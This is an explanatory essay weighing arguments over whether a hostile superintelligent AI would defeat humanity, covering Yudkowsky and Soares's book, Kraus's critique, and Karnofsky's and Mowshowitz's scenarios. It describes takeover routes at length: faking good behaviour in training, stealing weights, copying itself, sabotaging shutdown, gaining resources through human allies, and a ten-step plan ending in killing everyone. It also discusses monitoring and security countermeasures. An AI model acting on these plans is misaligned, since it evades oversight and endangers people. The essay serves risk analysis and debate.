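# Would a superintelligent AI win a conflict with humanity?

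## What the question assumes and what counts as winning

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is hypothetical AI that would exceed people at almost every mental task, including planning and invention. Researchers who study the dangers of advanced AI have long argued about what would happen if such a machine had goals hostile to humanity. One question in that debate is who would win if the machine tried to take control and people resisted.

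Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think humanity would have no chance. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares the fight to a cavalry regiment from 1825 meeting a modern army. The online companion page to the book's chapter on the subject is titled *We'd Lose*. Kraus (2025) replies in a Lawfare review of the book, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, that "intelligence is not the same as power" and that an AI's success is far from guaranteed.

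The distance between these positions is less clear than it looks. Yudkowsky and Soares assert a probability close to 100 percent. Kraus denies that the matter is settled, which is not the same as saying that humanity would win. "Win" also has several meanings in this literature, some much easier for an AI to achieve than others.

### The terms

Writers use "superintelligence" for machines of very different strength. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe artificial general intelligence (AGI) as able to do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. They place artificial superintelligence (ASI) far beyond that, and suggest that the gap between it and us might resemble the gap between us and frogs. The campaign group PauseAI uses a weaker definition in *AI takeover*, where a superintelligence need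 only surpass all humans in virtually every domain. Yudkowsky and Soares use a stronger definition than PauseAI's, in which ASI is "smarter than humanity collectively."

ASI, in the sense at issue between Yudkowsky, Soares and Kraus, exceeds every human, and humanity collectively, at almost every mental task. Exceeding humanity collectively is the harder condition to meet. As Grace (2022) points out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann's help. A machine somewhat cleverer than von Neumann could therefore outthink every living person and still accomplish much less than a large organisation of ordinary scientists.

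A misaligned AI is one whose goals conflict with what people want. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* adds the condition that no other group of humans controls the AI either. This excludes a dictator who conquers the world with an obedient superintelligent AI, which would be terrible but would leave a human in power.

A takeover attempt is a deliberate effort by one or more AIs to gain control that people could not take back. This is narrower than "loss of control", the more usual term in policy documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026) applies that term to AI systems that operate outside anyone's control when regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible." A society might drift into such a state without any AI having planned it, and might also get out again. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on emergency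 response, bases its whole taxonomy on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible". That difference matters here too, because if people recovered control after a year of fighting and enormous losses, the AI would have lost.

An AI or a set of AIs has a decisive strategic advantage when it would succeed in taking over if it tried. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the phrase in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. An AI could hold such an advantage for years without using it, which makes the advantage hard to detect. In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant proposed that the United States may have held a decisive strategic advantage when it alone had the atomic bomb. Another objected that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much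 of its army, territory and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it. The United States never tried to take over, so nobody can settle the question, even decades later. There may also be no sharp threshold, because an attempt succeeds with some probability, and successive AIs might each have a better chance than the one before.

### If it exists, is hostile and tries

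The question assumes that a hostile ASI exists and tries to defeat humanity, and leaves open only what happens next. Holden Karnofsky sets up the problem this way in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog, Cold Takes. He asks readers to suppose that, "for some weird reason", people keep designing AI systems that work together to overthrow humanity, and then to consider how the conflict would go. He postpones the question of why an AI might want this.

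Keeping the steps separate prevents the common mistake of reading someone's overall estimate of AI risk as an estimate of who would win the conflict. To use invented numbers, a person might give a 50 percent chance that anyone builds an ASI, a 20 percent chance that this ASI would be hostile and attempt a takeover, and a 95 percent chance that the attempt would succeed. The overall chance of a takeover is then 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.95, or 9.5 percent. This person can consistently think that a takeover is unlikely and that humanity would almost certainly lose the conflict.

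High overall estimates are more informative, because a product of probabilities can never be larger than its smallest factor. Kraus recalls that Yudkowsky once told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI. If Yudkowsky expects that death to come through a successful takeover, he has to put the probability of every step at 99.5 percent or higher, including the chance that a hostile ASI succeeds if it tries. Kraus can therefore reject the estimate by doubting any one step, and most of his review concerns steps other than the takeover's success, namely how hard it is to give an AI the right goals and how the world might change before an ASI arrives.

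### Surviving, taking control, killing everyone

Accounts of an AI victory often conflate three outcomes: the AI survives attempts to shut it down, humanity permanently loses control of its future, and humanity dies out.

Of the outcomes that might count as winning, survival is the easiest for an AI to achieve. Karnofsky, on Cold Takes, treats it as a first step. In his scenario, AIs begin by finding computers that nobody will switch off, perhaps by recruiting human allies to rent servers or by faking records so that a company believes its machines are busy with its own work. After that, they build up the weapons, money and access to other people's systems that might let them overpower everyone else. He compares an AI base at the intermediate stage to a small country that stronger ones hesitate to attack. The comparison is apt, but such a country is still far from conquering the world. Even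 if people could never delete every copy of a rogue AI, it would not follow that the AI would win.

In this question, an AI wins if humans permanently lose control over the future, even if no one dies. This outcome is called disempowerment. According to a footnote in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, scenarios in which people can never regain control will not always lead to extinction; they range from dystopias to humanity being pushed entirely to the margins.

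Human extinction is harder to cause than it sounds, at least by known means. According to a Scientific American analysis of what an AI could do with nuclear weapons and disease, there are too few warheads to irradiate all of the world's farmland. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The analysis also concludes, however, that a combination of engineered pathogens is a plausible extinction threat. Even if some people survived, a nuclear attack or pandemic on this scale would wreck human civilisation and could leave the survivors unable to resist the AI.

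Estimates from Redwood Research show that someone can expect disempowerment without expecting extinction. They assume that misaligned AIs have already seized effectively all power. The main danger to people after that is industrial growth, because AIs that covered the Earth with factories and power plants would kill everyone as a side effect unless they had some reason to avoid it. Even a faint preference for human survival might be enough, because keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a year and use perhaps less than a billionth of the resources the AIs would eventually command. The estimates also account for people whom AIs might kill while seizing power and a small chance that the AIs actively want people dead. Altogether, they give about a 25 percent chance of literal extinction and an expected death toll of about half of everyone alive.

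Someone who accepts the 25 percent figure and gives a hostile ASI an 80 percent chance of success should put the chance of disempowerment at 80 percent but the chance of extinction by this route at only 20 percent.

Redwood Research's figures are guesses, and the author describes the piece as low-effort notes. A commenter who follows the same reasoning gives only a 10 to 15 percent chance that the AIs would care about people even slightly, which makes the extinction estimate much higher. The two disagree about how AIs would behave after winning. Whether AIs would win is a separate question, and evidence about one does little to answer the other.

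The outcome also doesn't depend simply on how powerful the AI is. The Redwood notes suggest that weaker AIs might kill a larger share of people, since they would have more trouble securing control while their opponents were alive. Failed attempts to take control could also kill many people. A conflict could even destroy humanity and leave no AI in charge, if it ruined machinery the AI depended on. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* argues that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it, because a ruler has to be safe from later attacks.

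### Could, probably would, almost certainly would

Writers also differ in how strong a claim they make, sometimes without seeming to notice. An introductory article by AISafety.info concludes that a superintelligence "could win against us" and "may well" find a plan that works. PauseAI argues that an attempt by an ASI is "likely to succeed." Yudkowsky and Soares say we'd lose. On a natural reading, AISafety.info's claim requires only a chance too large to ignore, PauseAI's requires a chance above one half, and Yudkowsky and Soares's requires something like 95 or 99 percent.

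The near-certain-defeat view is that humanity would almost surely lose to a hostile ASI. Kraus takes the uncertain-outcome view, which is that an ASI could win but its victory is far from assured. The uncertain-outcome view is broad enough to include both people who put the AI's chances at 20 percent and people who put them at 80 percent.

A superintelligent AI's victory could be uncertain and still be 95 percent likely. A critic who describes one realistic way a takeover might fail refutes only the claim that the AI is 100 percent certain to win. To bring a 99 percent estimate down to 50 percent, the critic would have to show that such failures are common enough that together they would defeat the whole attempt in about half of all cases.

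A good objection can deserve to change a moderate's mind and still leave a confident pessimist nearly as confident as before. Suppose a critic produces evidence that is five times as likely to turn up if humanity would win as if it would lose, which is strong evidence by most standards. Someone who was 99 percent sure that humanity would lose started with odds of 99 to 1. Bayes' rule divides those odds by five, which gives 19.8 to 1, or about 95 percent. The same evidence would take someone who started at 60 percent down to 23 percent. It is probably more productive to argue about whether the pessimist was justified in starting at 99 percent.

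The opposite mistake is to infer that an AI would take over from the fact that it could. A vivid and physically possible story of a takeover shows that one could happen, not that it would, because the story includes only the obstacles its author thought of, and the author decides how they turn out. Kraus is careful to avoid both mistakes. He writes that uncertainty "cuts both ways" and that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high, so he does not treat his doubts about Yudkowsky's confidence as a reason to relax.

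### Which AI, and in what world

The probability of victory also depends on the scenario, and people who disagree about the number are often picturing different ones. Much depends on how far the AI's abilities exceed those of the people it faces. Kraus doubts that an "only moderately superhuman" system would find it easy to invent the microscopic self-replicating factories in Yudkowsky and Soares's story. That doubt has less force if the AI exceeds us as far as we exceed frogs. People also become more capable as their tools improve, and Grace argues that the AI should be compared with a person equipped with the best available AI tools. Her example is an AI that makes art on its own initiative, which would be much faster than an artist in 2015 but hardly faster than one in late 2022, who had image generators.

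Karnofsky, on Cold Takes, estimates that the computing power needed to train the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each, a workforce equal to 5 or 10 percent of the world's working-age population. No single copy would be more capable than a talented human, but he thinks the copies could still defeat us if their population grew and they acted together. He therefore considers superintelligence sufficient but not necessary for an AI victory.

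The outcome also depends on what the AI controls at the start. Grace lists money, social standing, allies and a reputation for trustworthiness among the things that help anyone gain power, and she argues that an AI would not necessarily have them in abundance. An ASI confined to one data centre would have to acquire them while being closely watched. One that already managed companies and flew military drones would start with many of them, and Karnofsky expects businesses to grant that sort of access because doing so is profitable.

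Whether an ASI would win also depends on how advanced the rest of the world is. As the EA Forum entry observes, a technology that would have been sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, apply the same idea to competition between countries. A very advanced AI might give its owner a decisive strategic advantage over rivals who had only the AI of 2025, but not over rivals whose AI was one step behind. Their argument is about states, but it also applies to an AI acting on its own behalf. An ASI that appeared suddenly among today's institutions might be able to take over, while the same ASI might fail in a world that already had many other AIs nearly as capable, if enough of them sided with humanity.

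## The case that humanity would almost certainly lose

According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), people who expect humanity to lose believe that if someone activates a superintelligence before solving alignment (the problem of giving an AI the goals its makers intend), people can never regain control of it and civilisation almost certainly ends. They do not usually picture a long, close war. Four separate arguments support their view, so someone could reject one and still find another convincing. The arguments are based on the AI's skill, its technology, its numbers, and the weakness of human society against even a simple plan.

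### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

An amateur playing chess against Magnus Carlsen can be sure of losing without having any idea how it will happen. AISafety.info uses this comparison to explain why nobody can say exactly how a superintelligence would beat us. If you could reliably predict Carlsen's moves, you could play as well as he does. So if an AI were a much better planner than we are, we should expect to be unable to name its winning plan, and our failure to think of one is poor evidence that none exists.

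Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about Stockfish, a chess program that beats every human. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they call the details of the future "hard calls" but the outcome an "easy call".

The argument doesn't work for every game. A grandmaster has no advantage at noughts and crosses, because any adult who knows the game can force a draw. AISafety.info says the argument matters only if the space of strategies is large and complex, with room for surprisingly effective ones. It argues that the real world easily meets this condition. An AI could make money, persuade people, break into computers, invent things, or combine all of these in ways nobody has thought of. One of its examples is Satoshi Nakamoto, the anonymous inventor of Bitcoin, who made billions without doing anything that required being human.

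This condition is necessary but not sufficient. Chess has a vast space of strategies, yet even Stockfish will lose to a competent amateur if it starts with only a king and a few pawns. Games at material odds help to show how large a handicap skill can overcome. The argument from skill therefore also assumes that the AI would have a winning strategy from its starting position in the real conflict.

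Weaker players may also be bad at judging how far behind they are. *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* is a parable about Mr. Humman, a small-town chess player who gives himself a 40 percent chance against a visiting International Master. In the Elo rating system, a player rated *D* points below an opponent can expect to score 1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400)) per game, counting a draw as half a win. To score 40 percent against the Master, who is rated 2400, Humman would need a rating of about 2330. If his rating were 1600, he could expect to score about 1 percent.

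Humman loses and blames luck. The game had looked fine to him until the Master took his last rook, but the Master had repeatedly passed up chances to win so that the game would last long enough for Humman to learn something. People who feel that humanity would have a reasonable chance against an ASI might be making Humman's mistake. But the Master also tells Humman that Humman surely knows a great many things the Master doesn't, and that one player can be "just better" than another only because chess is so much smaller than the world. The two sides disagree about whether anyone could be "just better" at a conflict with all of humanity.

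*AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent*, a forum post written after Yudkowsky and Soares's book, rejects much of the book's reasoning but argues that an AI would still take all our power, without anything exotic, by consistently making slightly better decisions than we do. The post illustrates this with a team video game in which a player's odds of winning triple with every 1,500 rating points. The best players are about 12,000 points above average, which is eight such steps, so their odds in an average game would be 3^8 to 1, or 6,561 to 1.

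That is an enormous advantage, though, and one step gives only 3 to 1. A better defence of the post's claim is that small advantages add up over many decisions. Suppose an AI wins each exchange 51 percent of the time, the exchanges are independent, and whoever wins most of them wins the conflict. The AI would win about 58 percent of conflicts with 100 exchanges and about 98 percent of those with 10,000. But if a single early decision could settle the conflict, such as whether a company notices a theft of computing power and shuts the AI down, the AI's small advantage would not grow in this way.

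The post also makes a shorter argument, which defines intelligence as the ability to choose what happens despite active opposition. An AI more intelligent than all humans would then win by definition. But people who doubt that an ASI would win can instead doubt that a machine that outthinks everyone would be "intelligent" in this unusual sense.

The argument from skill may be less common than its prominence suggests. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how speakers argue about AI risk, found that four speakers argued, six times in total, that a vastly more intelligent AI could predict and exploit people, who would be unable to control or resist it. Twelve speakers made another argument, fourteen times in total, that is mostly about the AI's goals and in which humanity's defeat is only the last step. Many people who worry about a hostile superintelligence seem to take its victory for granted.

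### Faster thought, more copies and unknown inventions

Yudkowsky and Soares's chapter on the conflict explains how an AI could threaten people from inside a computer and whether it would need a long time to develop a decisive technological lead, according to *Resources for Chapter 6*, an online companion to the book. AI Frontiers reports that in their account, the AI begins by paying or blackmailing people to act for it. Yudkowsky and Soares mention Truth Terminal, a chatbot on the social network X that asked its audience for money to hire a server and now holds more than $50 million in cryptocurrency. People will evidently give money to an AI that amuses them, but it is less clear what they would do for an AI they knew was trying to overthrow them.

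The AI would also think faster. *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. An AI wouldn't necessarily think faster than a person by the same factor, since a single thought might take an enormous number of switches. The essay's better example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to far surpassing every human player in three days, without seeing any human games. However, AlphaGo Zero could practise by playing against itself, and an AI couldn't practise a takeover by attempting thousands of real ones.

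An AI could also copy itself. AI Frontiers contrasts this with the roughly twenty years it takes to produce a human adult, and adds that all the copies would work towards the same goal. Copying would also make an AI hard to remove. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes an AI that fakes good behaviour during training and, by the time anyone finds out, could have made many copies of itself and sabotaged the systems for shutting it down. The paper concludes only that this would make a takeover hard to prevent. Rendall and colleagues (2026) make the same point, suggesting that an ASI could spread over the internet as computer viruses do now, or persuade people to leave it switched on.

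Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligent AI's most important advantage would be inventions that people could not foresee. They compare the conflict to a cavalry regiment fighting a modern army. The regiment would lose partly because its officers had never imagined the weapons they were facing. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they point out that most of the world learned of the atomic bomb only when the United States dropped one on Japan. They say they can't predict which technologies a superintelligent AI would develop. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, they explain that they are more confident its technology would end up close to the limits of what physics allows.

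Even if they are right about this, the AI could still lose if it gets the technology too late. An ASI that needed thirty years to build a decisive weapon might not have that long. Yudkowsky and Soares accept in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* that even very fast thinkers must sometimes wait for results, but they expect the delay to be much shorter than most people suppose.

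The middle of the book tells a story about how this might happen. A company called Galvanic trains an AI, Sable, which turns out to have aims of its own. Sable escapes the company's control, expands in secret and causes a global pandemic, which The Spectator's *The end is nigh* describes as an engineered "mega-cancer". The story ends with a superintelligence that uses up the Earth and spreads into space.

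AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a guide to a video version of the story, quotes the story's figures for how much Sable thinks. Sable runs on 200,000 processors for sixteen hours, and each processor produces a hundred "vectors", or long lists of numbers, every second. That makes more than a trillion vectors. If each one were worth a single English word, a person thinking at 200 words a minute for sixteen hours a day would need about fourteen thousand years to get through them. The calculation measures only the amount of thinking, and a trillion words of thought could contain a lot of repetition. Sable also thinks better the more processors it uses at once. AI in Context left this out of its video and had Sable run as many separate copies, to show that the story doesn't depend on a breakthrough in how AIs work.

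Yudkowsky and Soares offer the story as an example, not a forecast. In *Resources for Part II*, they say that each event may seem plausible by itself, but that any particular path soon becomes very unlikely as the number of choices grows. For example, ten successive events with a 70 percent chance each would all happen less than 3 percent of the time. They think the outcome is much easier to predict than the path, because many paths lead to it. They made Sable's rise unusually slow and easy to follow, and the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says they made Galvanic fairly careful so that Sable would face a challenge. They also wanted to show how many options an escaped AI would have. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* also treats the story as an example with appropriate caveats.

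So showing that one of Sable's schemes would fail doesn't refute Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect an AI to have others. But the story also can't establish that nearly all the paths end badly. That claim rests on the technology argument, especially the premise that an ASI could develop overwhelming inventions before people could stop it.

Someone could try to test this premise. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* proposes choosing a specific technology, specifying the number of AI workers, their speed and the machinery they control, and then estimating how long they would take to develop it. Without such estimates, people can accept everything Yudkowsky and Soares say about the limits of physics and still disagree by decades about when an ASI would reach those limits.

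### A very large population of ordinary minds

Karnofsky, writing on Cold Takes, avoids most of these difficulties by assuming an AI no cleverer than a capable person. It could do whatever a human could do while working remotely from a computer. He compares the computing power needed to train such an AI with the amount needed to run it, and estimates that the hardware used for training could then run several hundred million copies.

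Karnofsky takes his figures for training and running the AI from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computing power it would take to create an AI that could transform the world. He assumes that training takes 10^30 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and that running one copy takes 10^14 per second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 317 million years, or run about 317 million copies for one year. Karnofsky rounds the number of copies to 300 million, which is more than a thousand times the number of people employed by Intel or Google and more than a hundred times the size of the American armed forces, including reserves.

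The number of copies depends only on the ratio between the computing power needed to train the AI and the computing power needed to run it. If a copy took ten times as much computing power to run, there would be about 30 million copies, and if it took a hundred times as much, there would be 3 million. Three million tireless scientists and programmers would still be extraordinary, but they wouldn't rival the human workforce. Karnofsky's figures assume the AI arrives fairly early, around 2036, and he says the report's central assumptions would give even more copies. He also acknowledges that treating the AI as a single system from a single training run is a simplification.

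These copies could earn money to rent more computers and do research on running more copies on each one. Karnofsky thinks their population could quickly reach billions, with an economy at least as big as ours. He compares this to a huge and growing number of highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet. Most of us would worry about that even if they were no more intelligent than we are.

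Karnofsky imagines AIs that mostly behave well while businesses give them more and more power. They wait, as a population might avoid hopeless attacks on its government until a revolution has a real chance. Some get caught misbehaving along the way, but the world keeps using AI. Karnofsky expects such warning signs but doubts they would be enough, since people in civil wars can go from peace to fighting very quickly.

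The AIs' main weakness is that most of them run in a few large groups of servers. If their intentions became obvious too early, people could attack the servers or switch them off, so in Karnofsky's scenario the AIs begin by securing a base. If the base officially belonged to human allies, the authorities might have trouble recognising the danger. Once the AIs attacked, people would struggle to use their own AIs and robots, many of which would be on the other side.

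Keeping the number of AIs small might not protect humanity. The world could still be full of computers able to run human-level AIs but mostly not running them, which Karnofsky, quoting the researcher Carl Shulman, describes as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single AI that escaped human control could then rent or take over servers and copy itself with little competition.

All of this depends heavily on the AIs acting together. Karnofsky asks readers to assume that they do, and says little about how they would coordinate, beyond noting that they could open email accounts and write to each other. He considers the objection that many companies and governments would have AIs, which might balance each other, and answers that the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans are what matter. That follows if all the AIs are on one side, but if half of the 300 million copies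 worked loyally for people, the numerical advantage would disappear.

Karnofsky's conclusion is also weaker than the view that defeat is nearly certain. He says that AIs "could" defeat us and that a large population of them would "likely" find some way to be safe from shutdown. His argument supports the claim that humanity could lose even to AIs well short of superintelligence, but it gives less support to the claim that defeat is nearly certain rather than likely.

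### Ten steps with no new science

In 2023, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, tried to find out why so many people expected humanity to survive a hostile ASI. He described one that was loose on the internet, could copy itself, was much faster and smarter than people, and wanted to kill everyone. Then he took away most of the advantages that make people suspicious of such stories. The AI could not improve its own intelligence or do fundamental science, and it had no special method of controlling minds. It had to follow a plan that an ordinary person could understand:

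1. Get money and other resources.
2. Pay people, or persuade them in other ways, to do what it wants.
3. Use them to get things done in the world.
4. Prevent other ASIs from existing.
5. Gain more power.
6. Repeat any of this as necessary.
7. Get through the period when people notice, because they don't shut down the internet and ban computers.
8. Put its own people in control.
9. Automate the infrastructure it needs, and anything else it likes.
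10. Kill everyone.

Mowshowitz thought that a superintelligent AI would obviously win. He argued that some humans already gather enough power to seize a country, even though each has a short life and can be in only one place at a time. The AI would have neither limitation. If its copies somehow failed to cooperate, a single copy could still think fast enough to do the work of hundreds of managers. He was also sure that people wouldn't shut it down, even if they knew about it. Some would say it was harmless, many companies would be making money from it, and the AI itself would join the argument. Even if people agreed to act, there would be no central computer to switch off.

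Mowshowitz thinks society is easy to exploit, so he was puzzled that humans don't exploit it much more often. He suggested that ambitious people lack the skill, have trouble cooperating, fear retaliation, and mostly don't want power enough to take the risk. An ASI would have fewer of these problems. But he admitted that these explanations seem to explain only part of the puzzle. A reader replied that a model of the world that fails to explain it has a giant hole in the middle, though the reader's own model had the same hole. Perhaps society has defences that neither of them noticed and that an ASI would also face.

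Mowshowitz asked his Twitter followers about each step, telling them to assume that the previous steps had worked. They could say that the step had more than a 90 percent chance of working, that it would probably work, or that it probably wouldn't, or they could see the results without giving an opinion. On the plan as a whole, 34.1 percent thought the AI was favoured and 49.1 percent did not. On step 4 alone, 43.7 percent expected success and 48.6 percent expected failure.

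The answers make little sense as a chain of probabilities. If voters had treated each step as a separate obstacle and multiplied the chances together, far fewer than a third should have favoured the AI at the end. Mowshowitz concluded that roughly the same 30 percent of voters had rejected each of the later steps because they rejected the idea of an AI so much more capable than people. Most of the other doubters must have been worried about step 4, so he considered it the only step that was an important disagreement in its own right.

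About a third of voters even thought that humans would survive step 10, when the AI already controlled the world and needed nobody's help. That is hard to defend if the AI wants everyone dead. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) considers an AI that merely ignores human interests. It agrees that people would have little chance of protecting themselves, but looks for conditions under which they could still avoid catastrophe, such as when the AI has to compete with rivals for what humans produce. Some voters may have had an indifferent AI in mind.

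The polls are weak evidence about who would win. The voters were Mowshowitz's followers, whom he called a unique and biased sample, and many evidently ignored the instruction to assume that earlier steps had succeeded. The 34.1 percent figure is a share of votes, not a probability of victory, and those voters could be certain of something false. The conclusion about step 4 is also partly guesswork, because Mowshowitz could see only the totals for each question and inferred from them that the same people kept voting no. Still, the polls give some indication of what people disagree about.

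Mowshowitz agreed with the voters about the importance of step 4. He said that the plan depends mostly on it and that he had more or less "snuck" it in. If the AI can't prevent other ASIs from existing, they can fight back, and the scenario changes. Step 4 and Karnofsky's assumption of cooperation both ensure that people have no equally capable AI on their side. Anyone who doubts that premise has a reason to doubt both arguments, so they support the near-certain-defeat view less than two independent arguments would.

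In his later *Book Review* of Yudkowsky and Soares, Mowshowitz agrees with their title but would add "probably" before "dies". Rendall and colleagues are also cautious, quoting Rose Hadshar's 2023 conclusion that it is hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. Both statements are about the overall risk, not how likely humanity would be to lose the conflict itself. In 2023, Mowshowitz thought an ASI would be highly unlikely to fail once it had enough resources, had no rivals, and had survived attempts to shut it down.

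## The case that an AI could win but might not

People who reject the view that humanity would almost certainly lose may think only that nobody knows enough to be almost sure the AI would win, or they may think the AI would probably lose. Most of the critics discussed here argue only for the first, weaker claim, and several of their arguments are more convincing when applied to an AI somewhat cleverer than people than to an ASI.

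### Places where people could stop it

In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, a fictional AI called Sable gets past one obstacle after another, but Kraus sees in those obstacles many opportunities to make a takeover harder. More cautious researchers might have treated it as a warning when Sable began thinking in a new language that the company's tools could barely interpret. Better security might have kept Sable from stealing a copy of its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how an AI behaves. Stricter laboratories might have kept it from starting a pandemic. Kraus also suggests that cheap, fast language models could continuously check an AI's memories, outputs, emails and social media posts for signs of malice.

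Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to have other schemes, so tighter security at biology labs might only make it change its plan. But whatever its plan, an AI probably has to hide its intentions at first and get a copy of itself out of its makers' reach, so monitoring it and guarding its weights would obstruct many plans at once. How much these measures would help depends on how capable the AI is, since a cheap monitor might catch a slightly superhuman schemer but miss anything a true ASI wanted to hide.

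Kraus also objects that people in the story barely react. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most important open problem in mathematics, yet by Kraus's account its makers do no real safety testing and hundreds of companies adopt it just as uncritically. Intelligence agencies notice its cyberattacks but blame human hackers. A plague lasts for years without anyone suspecting an AI. Kraus finds this unrealistic today and even less plausible in a future where AIs have reached Sable's level. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in their online supplement that humanity isn't great at responding to shocks. Kraus thinks it would take a whole book to assess that claim.

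In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) gives reasons for and against expecting frightening incidents to make people control AI better. Such an incident could lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements. Nuclear accidents helped to turn some countries away from nuclear power, and people have so far chosen not to clone humans. But people can also respond to a warning in the wrong way. If they punish an AI for lying, they may train it to tell only the lies that nobody detects. A more capable AI can also better predict which attempts people would catch, so incidents might become rarer while the danger grew. Carlsmith finds climate change a sobering comparison, because scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and the problem is still getting worse.

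### How fast an AI could invent weapons

Yudkowsky and Soares's "best wild guess" is that a superintelligence would need less than a week to understand DNA well enough to design new forms of life. The journalist Timothy B. Lee writes in *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* (Understanding AI) that the weakest part of their argument is the idea that an AI would gain this sort of power over the physical world. He agrees with them that people won't be able to make AIs predictably follow instructions.

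Lee thinks Yudkowsky and Soares undermine their own guess. They argue that nobody can foresee what training an AI will produce, just as nobody, however clever, could have predicted that evolution would produce the peacock's tail. Lee thinks living things are unpredictable in the same way, so even a superintelligence would often have to run experiments, which are slow and often go wrong. He thinks wars and elections are also too complex for anyone to predict fully, and cites the military maxim that no plan survives contact with the enemy.

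However, an AI could use living things without being able to predict everything about them. Farmers improved wheat for thousands of years without knowing what a gene was, though that is the kind of slow trial and error Lee has in mind. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky and Soares expect an ASI to save time by running simulations, learning more from existing data, and designing its technology to work despite gaps in its knowledge. It would use its first experiments to build faster laboratories.

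Kraus accepts that all this could speed up research enormously, but nobody knows how much research a weapon would require. An AI working a thousand times faster than humans would finish a century of human work in about five weeks. Ten thousand years of human work would take it ten years, which would give people much longer to notice and respond.

### Intelligence and power

Grace argues that people are powerful mainly because of other people, and compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob benefits from discoveries that others have shared and accumulated, and from banks, the internet and other means of coordinating with strangers. Someone twice as clever as anyone else alive would be able to buy more of the same technology everyone else has, but wouldn't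 get technology that was twice as good.

Grace admits that this may not protect us. An AI could read most of what people have written and would probably coordinate better than we do, so the usual comparison with a clever individual might understate its position. She also points out that some achievements depend on the best individual. If no human can solve a certain kind of mathematical problem, the first AI to solve one surpasses all of humanity at that task, even if it is only slightly better than the best mathematician.

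An AI couldn't get a position in society just by reading. A person's power depends on whether they have a job, are a citizen, or are president, and people might not give an AI comparable rights. Its owners would probably keep the money it earned. Employers who couldn't check an AI's motives might prefer a person with good software, even if the AI did the work equally well. Grace describes a possible future in which AIs own nothing, can't vote and face general suspicion, but are so persuasive that there is a constant risk of people willingly handing them power.

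Grace finds few signs that intelligence brings power in today's world. People with an IQ of 130 apparently earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and elected politicians are, on average, only slightly more intelligent than the public. Grace also notes that elephants don't rule gnats. Similarly, Carlsmith notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice.

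None of this is very strong evidence about a hostile ASI. Clever accountants aren't trying to seize the state, and their salaries are a poor measure of what they could do if they tried. The differences between people might also be too small to tell us much. Grace disagrees, because the best and worst human chess players are about 2,000 Elo points apart, while an amateur may be only 400 to 2,800 points better than someone who moves at random. But a contest within the human range can still be very one-sided. Under the Elo formula, a player who is 2,000 points behind should expect to score about one point in 100,000 games.

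Lee objects to the chess comparison because both players start with equal resources, so a small difference in skill can be decisive. A rogue AI would start with far less than governments and large companies have. He points to the Second World War, when Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard helped build the atomic bomb and Alan Turing helped break German codes, but none of them gained much political power. Roosevelt, Churchill and Truman stayed in charge because only governments could enrich the uranium and intercept the messages. Fermi and Turing weren't trying to overthrow anyone, though, so the examples are better evidence that a brilliant idea may be useless without factories, which the person who has the idea may not own.

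Grace also questions how much better than people AIs could be at some tasks. Forks, for example, are already about as good as they can be. In other areas, improvements on each side might cancel out, as when superb AI prosecutors face superb AI defence lawyers. But she thinks AIs probably could do much better than people at competitive tasks, because a little more skill remains useful as long as the opponent keeps competing. A takeover attempt is a competition, so the improvements would cancel out only if humanity also had a capable AI on its side. Lee expects that it would. He thinks the first superhuman AI will be only slightly cleverer than the cleverest people and that rival companies will catch up within months, so a rogue AI would face humans advised by the second-best AI.

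The main limitation of Grace's arguments is that by "superhuman" she means somewhat more capable than the most capable person. Comparisons with individuals, such as Alice or a brilliant physicist, don't help much in judging an ASI that outthinks humanity collectively. Grace says that AIs slightly more capable in total than John von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but that AIs as capable as a million human civilisations probably could. Her points about money, trust, allies and legal standing still apply to an ASI if people can stop it before it acquires them.

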